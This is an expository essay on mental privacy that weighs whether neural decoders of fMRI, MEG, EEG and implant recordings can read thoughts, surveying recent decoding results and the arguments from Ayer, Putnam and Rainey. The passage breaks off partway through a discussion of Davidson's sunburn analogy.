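# Mental privacy, first-person authority and the decoding of thoughts from the brain

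## What makes a mind private, and why brain reading is thought to threaten it

Mental privacy is the privacy of a person's thoughts, feelings and sensations. *Is Mental Privacy Defensible?* (Ahmed, 2021) traces the idea to Descartes and Locke. In the seventeenth century, Descartes pictured the mind as an inner space whose contents its owner cannot doubt, and Locke soon afterwards proposed that each person has an internal sense for observing what goes on there. For most of the time since, people could learn what was in someone else's mind only from what that person did and said. Neuroscientists can now also record a person's brain activity and feed the recording to a neural decoder, a trained statistical model that estimates what the person perceives, says, imagines or thinks.

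Suppose a woman lying in a brain scanner says silently to herself, "I don't want to move to Leeds." She has told nobody this. A decoder trained on earlier recordings of her brain produces a guess that matches her sentence word for word, and it appears on a screen where her husband is standing. Most people would say she has lost some of her privacy. Exactly what she has lost depends on what made the thought private to begin with, and philosophers have meant several different things by calling a thought private.

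### Mind reading, brain reading and their targets

*Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* distinguishes two familiar uses of the phrase "mind reading". In science fiction, it means telepathy, in which someone directly views another person's thoughts. In psychology, it means any inference about another person's mental states, which is how people ordinarily understand one another. A husband reads his wife's mind in this second sense when he notices that she goes quiet whenever Leeds comes up and concludes that she is unhappy about the move.

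Brain reading is mind reading from measurements of the brain. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* (Mecacci and Haselager, 2017) restricts the term to inferences that rest on brain measurements alone, and distinguishes it from using the same equipment to control a device. Someone who steers a cursor through a brain–computer interface has to produce a signal that the software can recognise, but can do so by imagining a clenched fist or by doing sums, as long as the signal moves the cursor reliably. In brain reading, the aim is to find out the mental state itself. The polygraph registers a general bodily disturbance of the kind that goes with strong emotion. It might show that a question about Leeds upset the woman, but it could not produce her sentence.

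Mental states also differ in how long they last. An occurrent state is one that a person is in at a particular moment, such as a thought, a pain or a flash of anger. A trait is a lasting disposition. A person with a high degree of trait anxiety is prone to feel anxious in many situations, and has the trait even when calm. Mecacci and Haselager explain that the anatomy of a brain can bear on a trait (one study they cite links psychopathy to a weakened bundle of nerve fibres), whereas an occurrent state shows up only in brain activity. Researchers sometimes infer a trait from occurrent states. In an experiment that Mecacci and Haselager describe, Ponseti and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of possible sexual partners of different ages and sexes in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. They used the volunteers' responses to identify which of them were pedophiles, a fact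 that those men had already admitted, and classified 95% of the volunteers correctly, with no false positives. They measured arousal at that moment and inferred the lasting preference from which pictures had caused it.

The philosophical dispute over mental privacy is mostly about occurrent states. Few people would claim to be the final authority on their own self-control or courage, and their friends may well be better judges of both. But the woman does seem to be the final authority on the sentence that went through her head a second ago.

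### Ayer's four senses

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer took up the question in "Privacy", a 1959 lecture to the British Academy reprinted in *The Concept of a Person* (1963). Following Ayer, Ahmed starts by contrasting minds with physical objects. A table is public because nothing about it makes it more available to one observer than to another. Someone in the next room cannot see it, but can do so by walking through the door. There seems to be no similar way to observe another person's thoughts and sensations.

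Mecacci and Haselager report that Ayer found at least four ways in which mental states can be private, and they apply his distinctions to brain reading. The list may be incomplete, and a state that is private in one way need not be private in the others.

A mental state is *incommunicable* if its owner cannot fully express it to another person. For example, someone might describe the smell of a grandparent's house accurately and still feel that the description leaves something out.

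*Special access* is a person's way of knowing their own mental states that nobody else can use to know them. A man's colleagues may learn that he has a headache by seeing him rub his temples, but he knows it without observing his own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides the traditional idea of privileged access into the claim that a person's knowledge of their own mind is especially secure and the claim that they sometimes get it by a method available to no one else. Alston's *Varieties of Privileged Access* (1971) similarly describes the common view as holding that such knowledge is both different from other people's knowledge of that mind and superior to it. Special access concerns only the method, which can be exclusive to one person without being particularly good.

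Having special access to a mental state doesn't make it incommunicable, though Richard Rorty complains in *Wittgenstein, privileged access, and incommunicability* (reprinted 2014) that philosophers often confuse the two. A man with a headache can say "I have a headache", and his colleagues will understand him. They then know what he knows, though they learned it from him rather than by feeling the pain.

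A state is *unshareable* if two people cannot have the very same one. Ahmed imagines two people with stomach pains after the same bad meal. In one sense they have the same pain, since the two pains may feel exactly alike. In another sense there are two pains, one each, just as there would be two bruises. Unshareability concerns the second sense and implies nothing about who can know of the pains. Raleigh, in *Phenomenal Privacy, Similarity and Communicability*, distinguishes the claim that nobody else can experience a feature of someone's consciousness from the claim that nobody else can know what it is like. Raleigh then argues that, for normal, rational people, the two claims are either both true or both false.

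Finally, a state is *incorrigible* if nobody else could ever show the person's sincere report of it to be mistaken. If a patient says her knee still hurts, her doctor would be foolish to reply that it does not, even if the X-ray is clean. Mecacci and Haselager give the example of someone who says "That's how I feel it", and they claim only that this settles the matter in many cases. Incorrigibility differs from infallibility, which would mean that the person's own belief about the state cannot be false. It is also a stronger claim than first-person authority, the presumption that a sincere statement about one's own present state of mind is true.

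### The power to keep a thought to oneself

When people say that their thoughts are private, they usually mean that they can decide whether others learn what they are thinking. A guest who dislikes the dinner, for example, can still tell the host that it was delicious. This control over disclosure does not appear on Ayer's list.

The woman in the scanner shows how different the two kinds of privacy are. If she could not put part of what she felt about Leeds into words, the printed sentence does not capture that part, which remains as incommunicable as before. Her husband had to read a screen to learn of the thought and she did not, so she still has special access to it. He now has a belief about her thought but does not have the thought itself, so it is no more shared than it was. Her incorrigibility is also intact, since the printout agrees with her and nobody has shown any of her reports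 to be mistaken. Even a perfect guess has left her thought private in all four of these senses, but she has lost the choice of whether to tell him, and perhaps of when and how.

Conversely, a person could lose incorrigibility without losing control over disclosure. This would happen if a device could prove a sincere report of pain wrong, but worked only when the patient switched it on.

A mental state can also be hidden without being under its owner's control. In *A Private World*, McGinn considers a cat that cannot introspect, and argues that its mental states are private even though it has no superior knowledge of them, or any knowledge at all. Even if this is right, the cat cannot control whether it discloses those states, because choosing to disclose or withhold a thought requires some awareness of having it.

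People have never had complete control over what they disclose, since a blush or a trembling hand can give them away. Mecacci and Haselager call a mental state "apparent" if ordinary observation of behaviour is enough to identify it, and "non-apparent" if it is not. A sentence said silently to oneself is normally non-apparent, so a machine that printed it would be a major change. The fears that Mecacci and Haselager find in the press are of this sort, with journalists asking whether governments will use brain science to get into people's minds against their will. Their paper starts from Ayer's four senses, but its two criteria for judging threats to civil rights concern who decides whether a brain is read, and fit none of the four. Concealability is the extent to which somebody could read a brain without its owner noticing, and enforceability is the extent to which they could do so against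 the owner's wishes.

People have long worried about privacy in this way. Mecacci and Haselager recall the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who complained in 1890 that photographers and newspapers had invaded private life, and that new mechanical devices threatened to make public even what people whispered behind closed doors. Warren and Brandeis thought that people should choose who hears their whispers, not that a whisper was impossible to communicate or beyond correction.

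That "should" changes the subject from privacy as a fact about minds to privacy as a right. Ayer's senses describe how minds are, and so does the observation that people can usually keep their thoughts to themselves. A right is a claim about how people may treat one another, and it needs a different kind of argument. If anything, rights matter most where privacy is least protected in fact. There is good reason to have a right to the secrecy of letters because anyone can steam open an envelope, but nobody needs a right that strangers not feel her toothache, since they can't. So if decoders showed that thoughts are less hidden than people supposed, it would not follow that people had lost a right to keep them hidden. Whether such a right exists is a separate question, and Ryberg (2017), in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy*, doubts that anyone can easily say what would violate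 it, since hardly anyone objects to everyday mind reading, such as the kind people do over dinner.

### The threat as an argument

Philosophers saw the difficulty coming well before anyone had built a decoder. By Ahmed's account David Armstrong suggested in 1968 that a future machine might scan a human brain and reveal the person's mental states together with their contents, and took this possibility to show that knowledge of a mind cannot be private in principle. With decoders in place of Armstrong's imaginary machine, the argument has three premises:

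1. The brain realises mental states: some neural process implements every thought and feeling that a person has.
2. A decoder can infer those states from recordings of the brain.
3. The decoder's inferences could become as reliable as the person's own reports.

Therefore other people could know a person's thoughts without the person telling them, and they could be justified in overruling what the person says.

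These two conclusions need different support. The conclusion that others could know a person's thoughts without being told follows from premises 1 and 2 alone, provided "infer" in premise 2 means inferring well enough to count as knowing. A decoder that did slightly better than chance would provide only a hint. But a decoder could provide knowledge without being as reliable as the person, just as a husband can know that his wife is angry without being as good a judge of her anger as she is.

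Premise 1 is stronger than this conclusion requires. A decoder exploits correlations between brain activity and mental states, and would work equally well whatever explained them. Ayer notes, in the title essay of the 1963 book, that even Descartes's view of mind and body as separate entities leaves room for causal connections between them. If those connections are regular enough, someone who believes in an immaterial soul has as much reason to worry about decoders as a materialist has. Premise 1 is also of little use on its own. A neural process could implement the thought about Leeds without anybody being able to tell from the process which thought it is. Mecacci and Haselager say it is hard to make a method work consistently because brains differ from one person to the next and a single brain changes over time. How far premise 2 is true depends on what decoders have done.

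The conclusion about overruling people also needs premise 3. An engineer who observes the neural mechanisms underlying the woman's thought still has to interpret them, and the fact that they underlie her thought is no reason to prefer his interpretation to her report. Only a record of getting such things right could supply that reason, and premise 3 adds that record. Mecacci and Haselager observe that, once one accepts that neural mechanisms implement every mental state, some will see observing those mechanisms as a good or even compelling reason to override first-person reports, though they do not say that it would be one.

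Even so, premise 3 may be too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose that the woman and the decoder are each right nineteen times in twenty, and that they now disagree. At least one of them is wrong, but their records do not show which. Her husband would have reason for doubt, but to overrule her he would need further evidence, such as evidence that she was half asleep or that decoders are more accurate than people about thoughts of this kind.

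He would also need to know that she was being sincere. If she lies to him that she is looking forward to Leeds and the printout shows that she isn't, he may be right to reject what she says, but he has caught a lie rather than an honest error. Incorrigibility is a claim about sincere reports only, so catching liars would not refute it, though it would be another way for people to lose control over what they disclose.

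A harder problem is how anyone could establish premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that identifying a pain from a brain scan depends on earlier correlations between scans and people's introspective reports. Mecacci and Haselager similarly argue that, for many mental states, researchers studying decoders can find out which one a volunteer is in only by asking and assuming that the volunteer is cooperating. An experimenter can tell the volunteer which sentence to think, but must still trust that she thought it. If researchers test a decoder against such reports, they will count every disagreement as the decoder's error, so no decoder could be shown to be more reliable than the people it learned from. Anyone who thinks that a decoder could justifiably overrule a sincere person has to find another way to measure its accuracy.

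## How neural decoders work and what they can read

Researchers who build neural decoders mostly choose the content themselves, so they don't have to trust a volunteer's report of what she was thinking. They play her a story, show her a photograph or give her a sentence to type, so they know the right answer before the decoder guesses. This makes accuracy easy to measure, but it also means that most published successes concern material an experimenter supplied, rather than unprompted thoughts, such as those of a woman in a scanner who happens to think about Leeds.

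A high score can also mislead because decoders combine the brain signal with a lot of general information about what people tend to see and say. A fluent decoded sentence may come more from that information than from the brain signal.

### From recording to output

Every recording method has a drawback. fMRI locates activity to within a few millimetres, but blood oxygen changes slowly. Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, note that the response to a picture peaks four to six seconds after it appears and may take twenty seconds to die away, long enough for a speaker to say several sentences. MEG measures the magnetic fields of neural currents, and EEG measures electrical potentials on the scalp. Both take a reading about every millisecond, but neither locates activity very precisely. According to Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026),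 in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, the skull distorts magnetic fields less than electrical ones, which gives MEG an advantage over EEG. Electrodes on or inside the brain give a much clearer signal from a much smaller area, but placing them requires surgery. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field, describe an implant with 256 tiny electrodes, all in one part of the cortex that helps to control speech.

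The researchers then pair the recording with its content. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, used MEG recordings of one person listening to around 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and random sentences. They knew when each word began, so they could extract the three seconds of signal that followed and label it with that word.

A decoder is usually trained to predict a word's embedding instead of the word itself. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The decoder is a neural network with millions of adjustable settings. During training, software gradually changes these settings until the network's output for a stretch of signal is close to the embedding of the right word and far from those of other words. Researchers then test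 the network on recordings not used in training. Kwon and colleagues hold back whole runs of the experiment for this purpose. Slow changes in the body make neighbouring recordings resemble one another, so testing on a recording made seconds after a training one could overstate the decoder's accuracy.

The decoder turns numbers back into words by choosing among candidates. If there are only a few possible words, it can pick the one whose embedding is closest. Sentences are harder, since even a vocabulary of 92 words allows more than six billion five-word sequences. The software therefore builds a sentence from left to right, scoring the possible next words and keeping only the few best beginnings. Some decoders compare brain activity instead of embeddings. Liu, Kobayashi and Nishida (2026) explain in *MindAlign* that the fMRI language decoder of 2023 generates candidate sentences, predicts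 the brain activity each would produce, and compares these predictions with the actual scan.

Picture decoders work similarly. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe three stages in *A Survey of fMRI to Image Reconstruction*. The first compresses the scan, the second maps it onto an image embedding, and the third uses an image generator to produce a picture that matches the embedding.

The sentence a decoder displays can make it seem more capable than it is. Yang and colleagues point out that the sentence may be a choice from a list, a reconstruction of the gist or a verbatim transcription, and that each of these needs its own test. Picking the right sentence from a list of ten, for example, doesn't show that a decoder could have produced it without the list.

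### The decoding rule

The logic of combining a brain signal with background expectations comes from Bayes' theorem in probability theory:

P(content | signal) ∝ P(signal | content) × P(content)

The term on the left is the probability that the person heard, typed or thought a certain thing, given the recording. This is what the user of a decoder wants to know. P(signal | content), the likelihood, is the probability of obtaining this recording if that was the content, and the decoder estimates it from the paired examples. P(content), the prior, is the probability of the content before taking the recording into account. For words, a language model usually supplies it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to one, one calculates the product on the right for every candidate and divides each product by the sum of them all.

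Suppose that a volunteer is silently telling herself a story, and the decoder has already printed "I was chased by a". Only two candidates are left for the next word, "pear" and "bear". The brain recording is twice as probable if she said "pear" to herself as if she said "bear". But "chased by a bear" was much more common than "chased by a pear" in the language model's training text, so the model gives "bear" 9 times the probability of "pear". Multiplying these ratios gives "bear" a weight of 1 × 9 = 9 and "pear" a weight of 2 × 1 = 2. The probability of "bear" is therefore 9/11, or about 82%, and the decoder prints "bear".

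The decoder prints "bear" because of its language model, even though the evidence from the volunteer's brain pointed to "pear". It is right if she did say "bear", but wrong, and fairly confident, if she was telling a story about a monstrous pear. "Bear" is still a reasonable bet, because it is the more likely next word. But a decoder with a strong prior will do best on thoughts that anyone could have guessed, and worst on odd ones.

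Enough evidence can overcome the prior. If she repeated the word, and each new recording independently favoured "pear" by 2 to 1, two recordings would favour it by 4 to 1 and three by 8 to 1, which would still not be enough. A fourth would make it 16 to 1, and the decoder would switch to "pear" with a confidence of 16/25, or 64%.

Jayalath and Parker Jones use a version of the rule with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

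score of a sentence = sum of the brain scores of its words + λ × log P(sentence)

A word's brain score measures how well the network's output matches the word's embedding, and serves as the likelihood. The last term is the prior, which comes from a language model and is weighted by λ, a number the engineers choose. When λ is zero, the sentence depends only on the brain scores, and as λ grows, the output approaches what the language model would have produced on its own. Nobody could tell just by reading the sentence whether it depended mostly on the brain scores or on the language model.

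The 82% is correct only if both ratios are. A decoder that overestimates the quality of its signal, or relies on a language model trained on the wrong sort of text, will still produce high probabilities.

Picture decoders also have a prior, though it is less obvious. An image generator that has learned what photographs look like will turn even a poor signal into something like a photograph. Guo and colleagues warn that some apparent gains in image quality may come from the model learning the style of its training pictures.

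### How much of the output comes from the brain

The simplest control is to work out how accurate guessing would be. Someone who guesses among ten digits will be right 10% of the time. With ordinary text, though, a decoder that always printed "the" would be right quite often. Researchers can allow for this by using balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for each word so that common and rare words count equally.

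Researchers can also shuffle the data, so that each recording carries another recording's label, and repeat the evaluation many times. Shuffling breaks any link between brain and content but leaves word frequencies unchanged. Kwon and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a decoder of imagined digits. It was right on 22.6% of 1,000 test recordings, against 10% expected by chance, and a result that good would occur by chance fewer than once in 100,000 tries. The recordings therefore contained information about the digits, although the decoder was still wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

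A decoder that uses a language model needs a harder test, in which researchers remove the brain signal and see what the language model produces alone. In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) tried to recover the meaning of whole sentences that a volunteer had heard during MEG. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of about 1, their decoder scored 0.830 with brain data and 0.819 with noise in its place. An earlier sentence decoder that they tested for comparison scored 0.828 with brain data and 0.825 with noise. The measure evidently gives a high score to any fluent English sentence, and very little of either decoder's score depended on the brain data.

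Noise is not always a good enough substitute, as Jayalath and Parker Jones found when they examined a popular method of decoding heard words. The method cuts a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word and feeds all the windows of a sentence to the network together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap, and the network can infer each word's duration from the overlap without decoding any brain activity. Duration is a useful clue in English because few other words are as short as "the".

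To measure how much the clue helped, they replaced the MEG with an artificial signal that contained no information about the words, but cut it into overlapping windows at the same moments. The original method had a balanced accuracy of 22.3% on the fifty most common words with the MEG and 22.0% with the artificial signal. When they generated a separate artificial signal for each word, so that the windows no longer overlapped, accuracy fell to 5.8%. A control should remove only the brain signal from the input. This last one also removed the overlap, so anyone who had run it alone would have wrongly concluded that the brain was responsible for most of the 22.3%.

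Given real MEG one window at a time, the network scored 9.5%, less than half the original figure. This result is still a better basis for a decoder, because the network's predictions now depend on brain activity and add information that a language model doesn't already provide.

Liu and colleagues asked five Japanese speakers to look at photographs in an fMRI scanner and describe them silently. The decoder received both the scan and the photograph, so it could have written a fair description from the photograph alone. To test whether the scan helped, the researchers replaced it with random noise. In all five people, the output matched the person's own description better with the real scan. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the scores with the scan and with noise were 0.738 and 0.695 for the person with the largest improvement, and 0.758 and 0.742 for the person with the smallest. The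 scan therefore contributed something, but less than the descriptions alone might suggest. Liu and colleagues substituted the noise only after training, which biases the comparison somewhat in the scan's favour, since a network trained on real scans may do badly on noise simply because it is unfamiliar. Jayalath and Parker Jones trained their network on the artificial signals, which gave it the chance to learn to perform as well as it could without brain data.

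### Seeing, hearing and reading

Decoders' most impressive results are with pictures. Iyer and colleagues took a network that other researchers had trained on seven people and adapted it using about an hour of fMRI from an eighth, who was one of the paper's authors. In a later session, he looked at new photographs in the scanner. When he had seen a picture once, the decoder picked it out of fifty in 76% of trials, where chance is 2%. When he had seen it three times, accuracy rose to 90%. The fastest version, which answered about fifteen seconds after the picture appeared, was right in 36% of trials.

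These figures are for choosing from a set. When the same system generated a picture from scratch, the researchers compared it with the photograph he had seen and with another from the set. The picture was more like the correct photograph in 72% to 84% of comparisons, depending on how they measured similarity. Chance would be 50%. Brain-IT, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also reconstructs images that people have seen, after about an hour of fMRI data from each new person. A related technique, mind captioning, produces a written description of what a person sees or recalls.

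Heard speech is harder to decode, at least from outside the skull. Here too, decoders look more capable when they only have to choose from a set. In a 2023 experiment by Défossez and colleagues, a MEG decoder picked out the three-second clip a person was hearing from more than a thousand options with up to 41% accuracy. Transcription is usually measured by word error rate, the number of words one would have to change, add or delete to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the true sentence. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) puts the best word error rate for an earlier attempt to turn brain recordings into full sentences at 88%, even with a large language model's help, and concludes that usable performance requires several recordings of the same content.

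Jayalath and Parker Jones did much better on an easier task. They restricted the output to 92 words, chose sentences that a patient might need, and told the decoder when each word began and how many there were. After they removed the timing clue, the word error rate was 65.6% with one recording per word and 36.6% with five, a fall one would expect from the example of the pear and the bear. The five recordings came from five separate occasions on which the volunteer heard the word. An eavesdropper would not ordinarily have such recordings of a private thought, because people do not usually repeat a thought five times at moments the eavesdropper knows.

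Someone who reads "dog" thinks of its meaning but also sees three letter shapes, and a decoder might rely on the shapes alone. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) describes an experiment designed to make this harder. One volunteer, wearing 19 electrodes, read Sherlock Holmes stories for about 49 hours while a screen showed the words one at a time. The font, size, colour and spacing changed at random for each of the roughly 240,000 words, so the same word seldom looked the same twice.

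The researchers scored the decoder on whether it ranked each word among its ten best guesses from a pool of 512 recordings, then subtracted its score on shuffled data. The difference was reliably above zero, even for rare words. It shrank by about a third when they left out the electrodes nearest the visual areas, which suggests that some of it, but not most, came from vision. They also distinguished recognizing the current word from merely following the story's topic. A decoder that has detected that a conversation is about a murder can guess "knife" without any evidence of that word.

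This is a real advance on what was possible with EEG a few years ago, but ranking the correct word among the top ten candidates falls well short of producing a transcript. The test passages were also made up of words the decoder had already encountered, although the passages themselves were new.

### Typing

Brain2Qwerty, from researchers at Meta, decodes what people type. The study of its first version appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences* reports that 35 healthy volunteers in Spain briefly memorised Spanish sentences and typed them on a keyboard without magnetic parts. Twenty were recorded with MEG and twenty with EEG, including five who did both. The same decoder design got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% wrong with EEG. Accuracy varied widely between people, and The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text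 AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives a top accuracy of 80% of characters.

*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. The team recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The word error rate averaged 39%, and for the best participant, half of the decoded sentences had at most one wrong word. The team fine-tuned large language models to help with the decoding and used AI agents to rewrite and improve the software.

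*Text Without Typing* reports that the part of the system that identifies characters got about 50% of them wrong after 20 hours of training data and about 25% wrong after 90 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The error fell by eleven or twelve percentage points with each doubling of the data. That rate cannot last long, since another two or three doublings would take the error below zero, but nobody yet knows where the improvement will slow down. Training on all nine people together also worked much better than training on each alone, so a decoder can benefit from other people's brain data.

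We can learn rather little about private thought from Brain2Qwerty, however, because its volunteers were typing, and anyone standing behind them could have read the sentence off the keys. The decoder uses the brain activity that goes with a deliberate action. This is what a paralysed person needs, and Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) reports on a device that turns attempted typing into text. Speech decoders also rely on a deliberate action, since a person who attempts to speak has already decided to say something. Marquardt and colleagues describe implants that decode attempted speech almost perfectly, at conversational speed, from vocabularies of tens of thousands of words.

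### Silent speech and unprompted thought

Inner speech comes closer to what people mean by a private thought, and it also has much in common with speaking aloud. Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared syllables people said aloud with syllables they only imagined saying, in *Neural hierarchy for coding articulatory dynamics in speech imagery and production*. Yang and colleagues report from this study that several brain regions represented the movements of speech in a similar way in both cases. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) found that implants in the motor cortex could decode imagined sentences in real time.

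Decoding from outside the skull gives quite different results. Kwon and colleagues recorded imagined digits from one volunteer, who completed 12,000 trials. In each trial, a digit appeared on a screen for three quarters of a second while he silently said its name three times. The recording therefore contains his brain's response to seeing the digit as well as any activity from his inner speech, and the 22.6% score is for both together.

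An experiment by Csaky and colleagues, which Marquardt and colleagues summarise, suggests that seeing a word may matter a good deal to decoding it. The experiment used five words, so chance accuracy was 20%. When the volunteer read the words silently, decoders identified 30% to 40% of them, mainly from activity in the visual cortex about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared. When the volunteer said the words inwardly, whether on a cue or at will, accuracy was close to chance with every method the researchers tried.

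fMRI has done better with meaning than with wording. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* reports that the 2023 fMRI decoder could show which of five short stories a person was imagining. Again somebody had supplied the stories.

Marquardt and colleagues think there is a problem of principle in training a decoder directly on spontaneous inner speech. The training would require many hours of brain recordings with a transcript of what the person was thinking at each moment, and only a device that could already read minds could produce that transcript. Asking people afterwards does not help much. A volunteer may truthfully report having thought "I like bananas" without being able to say whether it was half a second ago or a second and a half, while the informative features of an EEG signal last for tens of milliseconds. If researchers tell her what to think and when,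 they know the timing, but the recording then includes her response to the instruction. She may also get bored and think about something else, and the researchers will not be able to tell from the data.

A decoder can learn from one kind of material and decode another, which makes the problem less circular. The 2023 fMRI decoder learned from stories that people heard and then worked, to a degree, on stories that they imagined. In the motor cortex, inner speech resembles a weaker form of attempted speech, so an implant might learn from attempted speech, which is easier to time. Marquardt and colleagues hope to use reading and listening as substitutes in training. The results still need to be tested. Yang and colleagues say that anyone who claims to have decoded self-generated language should let people choose content that the decoder has no other way of obtaining, and should have some way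 to check that the output conveys what they meant. If the thought was unprompted, checking still means asking the person who had it.

So premise 2 of the argument against mental privacy, that a decoder can infer mental states from recordings of the brain, is true of some states and not yet of others. It is true of seeing a photograph and, with an implant, of imagining saying a sentence. No result in the table below comes close to a machine that could print the woman's sentence about Leeds word for word, from outside her skull and without her being told to think it. The rows do not form a ranking, because the tasks and measures differ.

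| Target | Recording | Leading result | What the person had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen pictures | fMRI | Iyer and colleagues: right picture out of 50 in 76% of trials (chance 2%) | Look at photographs in a scanner for about an hour of training, then view new ones |
| Heard speech | MEG | Jayalath and Parker Jones: 36.6% word error rate, with 92 possible words and five recordings of each | Listen to around 80 hours of speech |
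| Read words | EEG | Marquardt and colleagues: true word in the top ten more often than on shuffled data, even for rare words | Read stories one word at a time for about 49 hours |
| Typed sentences | MEG | Zhang and colleagues: 39% word error rate | Type sentences for ten hours |
| Imagined digits | MEG | Kwon and colleagues: right digit in 22.6% of trials (chance 10%) | Say each digit silently three times while looking at it, over 12,000 trials |
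| Imagined sentences | Implant in the motor cortex | *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*: decoding in real time | Have an implant and imagine saying sentences |
| Spontaneous thought | EEG and MEG | No successful transcription; the nearest test, by Csaky and colleagues, was close to chance | Choose one of five words, say it inwardly and report it afterwards |

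## Whether a decoder reads thoughts or only brain signals

Better engineering could fill many of the gaps in that table, but some philosophers doubt premise 2 for a different reason. They think even a perfectly accurate decoder would read only brain signals, and that nobody can identify a thought from those signals without relying on something else. One of their arguments concerns what makes a thought the thought it is, and another concerns how much interpretation goes into a decoder's output. How much either argument proves depends on what the decoder is supposed to have done, since people use "mind reading" for at least three different things.

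### Category, identification and unrestricted recovery

The easiest kind of decoding correlates a brain signal with a category. Huth, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity*, used fMRI to work out which kinds of object and action were present in the films that people were watching. Police might also use such a correlation. Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, discuss showing a suspect a crime scene and looking for the brain response associated with familiarity. If the response appears, the suspect may have been there or may have seen the place on the news, and the police could not tell which from the response alone.

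A decoder does more when it identifies which of several known items a person has in mind. Kay and colleagues built a model that predicted the fMRI response to a picture from the picture's features, and used it to work out which picture a volunteer was looking at. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) reports that this worked with 1,000 candidates. Rainey and colleagues report that accuracy in such experiments can exceed 90%, but call this "not exactly" mind reading, because the picture came from a known list.

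Unrestricted recovery means finding out what someone is thinking when it could be anything. Printing the sentence about Leeds would require this. It doesn't require a list of every possible thought. Shirakawa and colleagues describe an experiment by Miyawaki and colleagues in which a decoder learned from 400 random patterns on a grid of ten by ten squares, each either light or dark. The decoder could then reconstruct patterns that weren't in its training data, including crosses and letters of the alphabet, from among 2^100 possibilities. It estimated the contrast of each part of the grid separately and combined the estimates, much as a speaker makes a new sentence from familiar words.

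Those volunteers were looking at the patterns, though. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review attempts to reconstruct pictures that people only imagine. All five decoders they compare did worse on imagined pictures than on seen ones, by between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points. In every study that scored a reconstruction against a target image, the volunteers were recalling pictures they had seen before. If they were asked to make up a beach instead, there would be no photograph of it to compare with the output, so none of these studies could measure how well a decoder recovers an invented image.

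### Twin Earth

The content of a thought is what it represents. For the woman in the scanner, it is that she doesn't want to move to Leeds. Content externalism is the view that the content of at least some thoughts depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so what is inside the thinker's body doesn't fully determine it.

The best-known argument for this view comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*. Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth and even has people who speak English. But the clear liquid in its lakes and seas, which they call "water", is not H₂O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. The year is 1750, and no chemist on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and the same words running through his head. Yet when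 Oscar thinks "water is wet", he is thinking about H₂O. Twin Oscar, who has never come across any H₂O, is thinking about XYZ. (Since human bodies are mostly water, the doubles couldn't be quite exact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out, Putnam has other examples that avoid the problem, such as one that switches aluminium and molybdenum.)

Putnam concluded that the meanings of words "just ain't in the head". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains how other philosophers extended the argument to thoughts. If Oscar's sentence and Twin Oscar's differ in meaning, the beliefs they express differ too. Tyler Burge argued that what a person believes also depends on how other people use words. He imagines a man who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The man is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints.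 But if he had lived the same life, in the same body, among people who used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, he would have had a different belief, and possibly a true one, although nothing inside him would have been different.

In *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, which appeared in 2025, the philosopher Stephen Rainey uses these cases against the idea that neurotechnology can read minds. The argument runs roughly as follows:

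1. To read a thought, one has to identify its content.
2. The content depends partly on the thinker's natural and social surroundings.
3. A brain recording captures only what happens in the brain.

Therefore a brain recording is not enough for reading a thought.

If a decoder printed "water" for both Oscars and we took the word to mean H₂O, the output would be wrong about one of them. Rainey aims only to raise enough doubt to make people describe the technology differently, not to prove externalism. Anyone can see the words on a page, even though reading them takes interpretation, but it isn't clear that the content of a thought is in the brain at all. Rainey therefore prefers to call what experimenters do "mental state prediction". On this view, neurotechnology does not newly infringe mental privacy in the strict sense. The danger is that people will reduce a person to a stream of data and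 give a model's predictions priority over her own perspective.

### Using the surroundings as evidence

Rainey's conclusion concerns a brain recording on its own, but the users of a decoder also know about the person's circumstances. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared thoughts with sunburn. A red patch of skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a patch with another cause looks identical. A doctor can still diagnose sunburn by looking at the skin, because she knows that her patient has spent the day on a beach. Similarly, an engineer who trains a decoder on a woman in London knows that her taps supply water, and can use that knowledge to identify some of her thoughts as thoughts about water.

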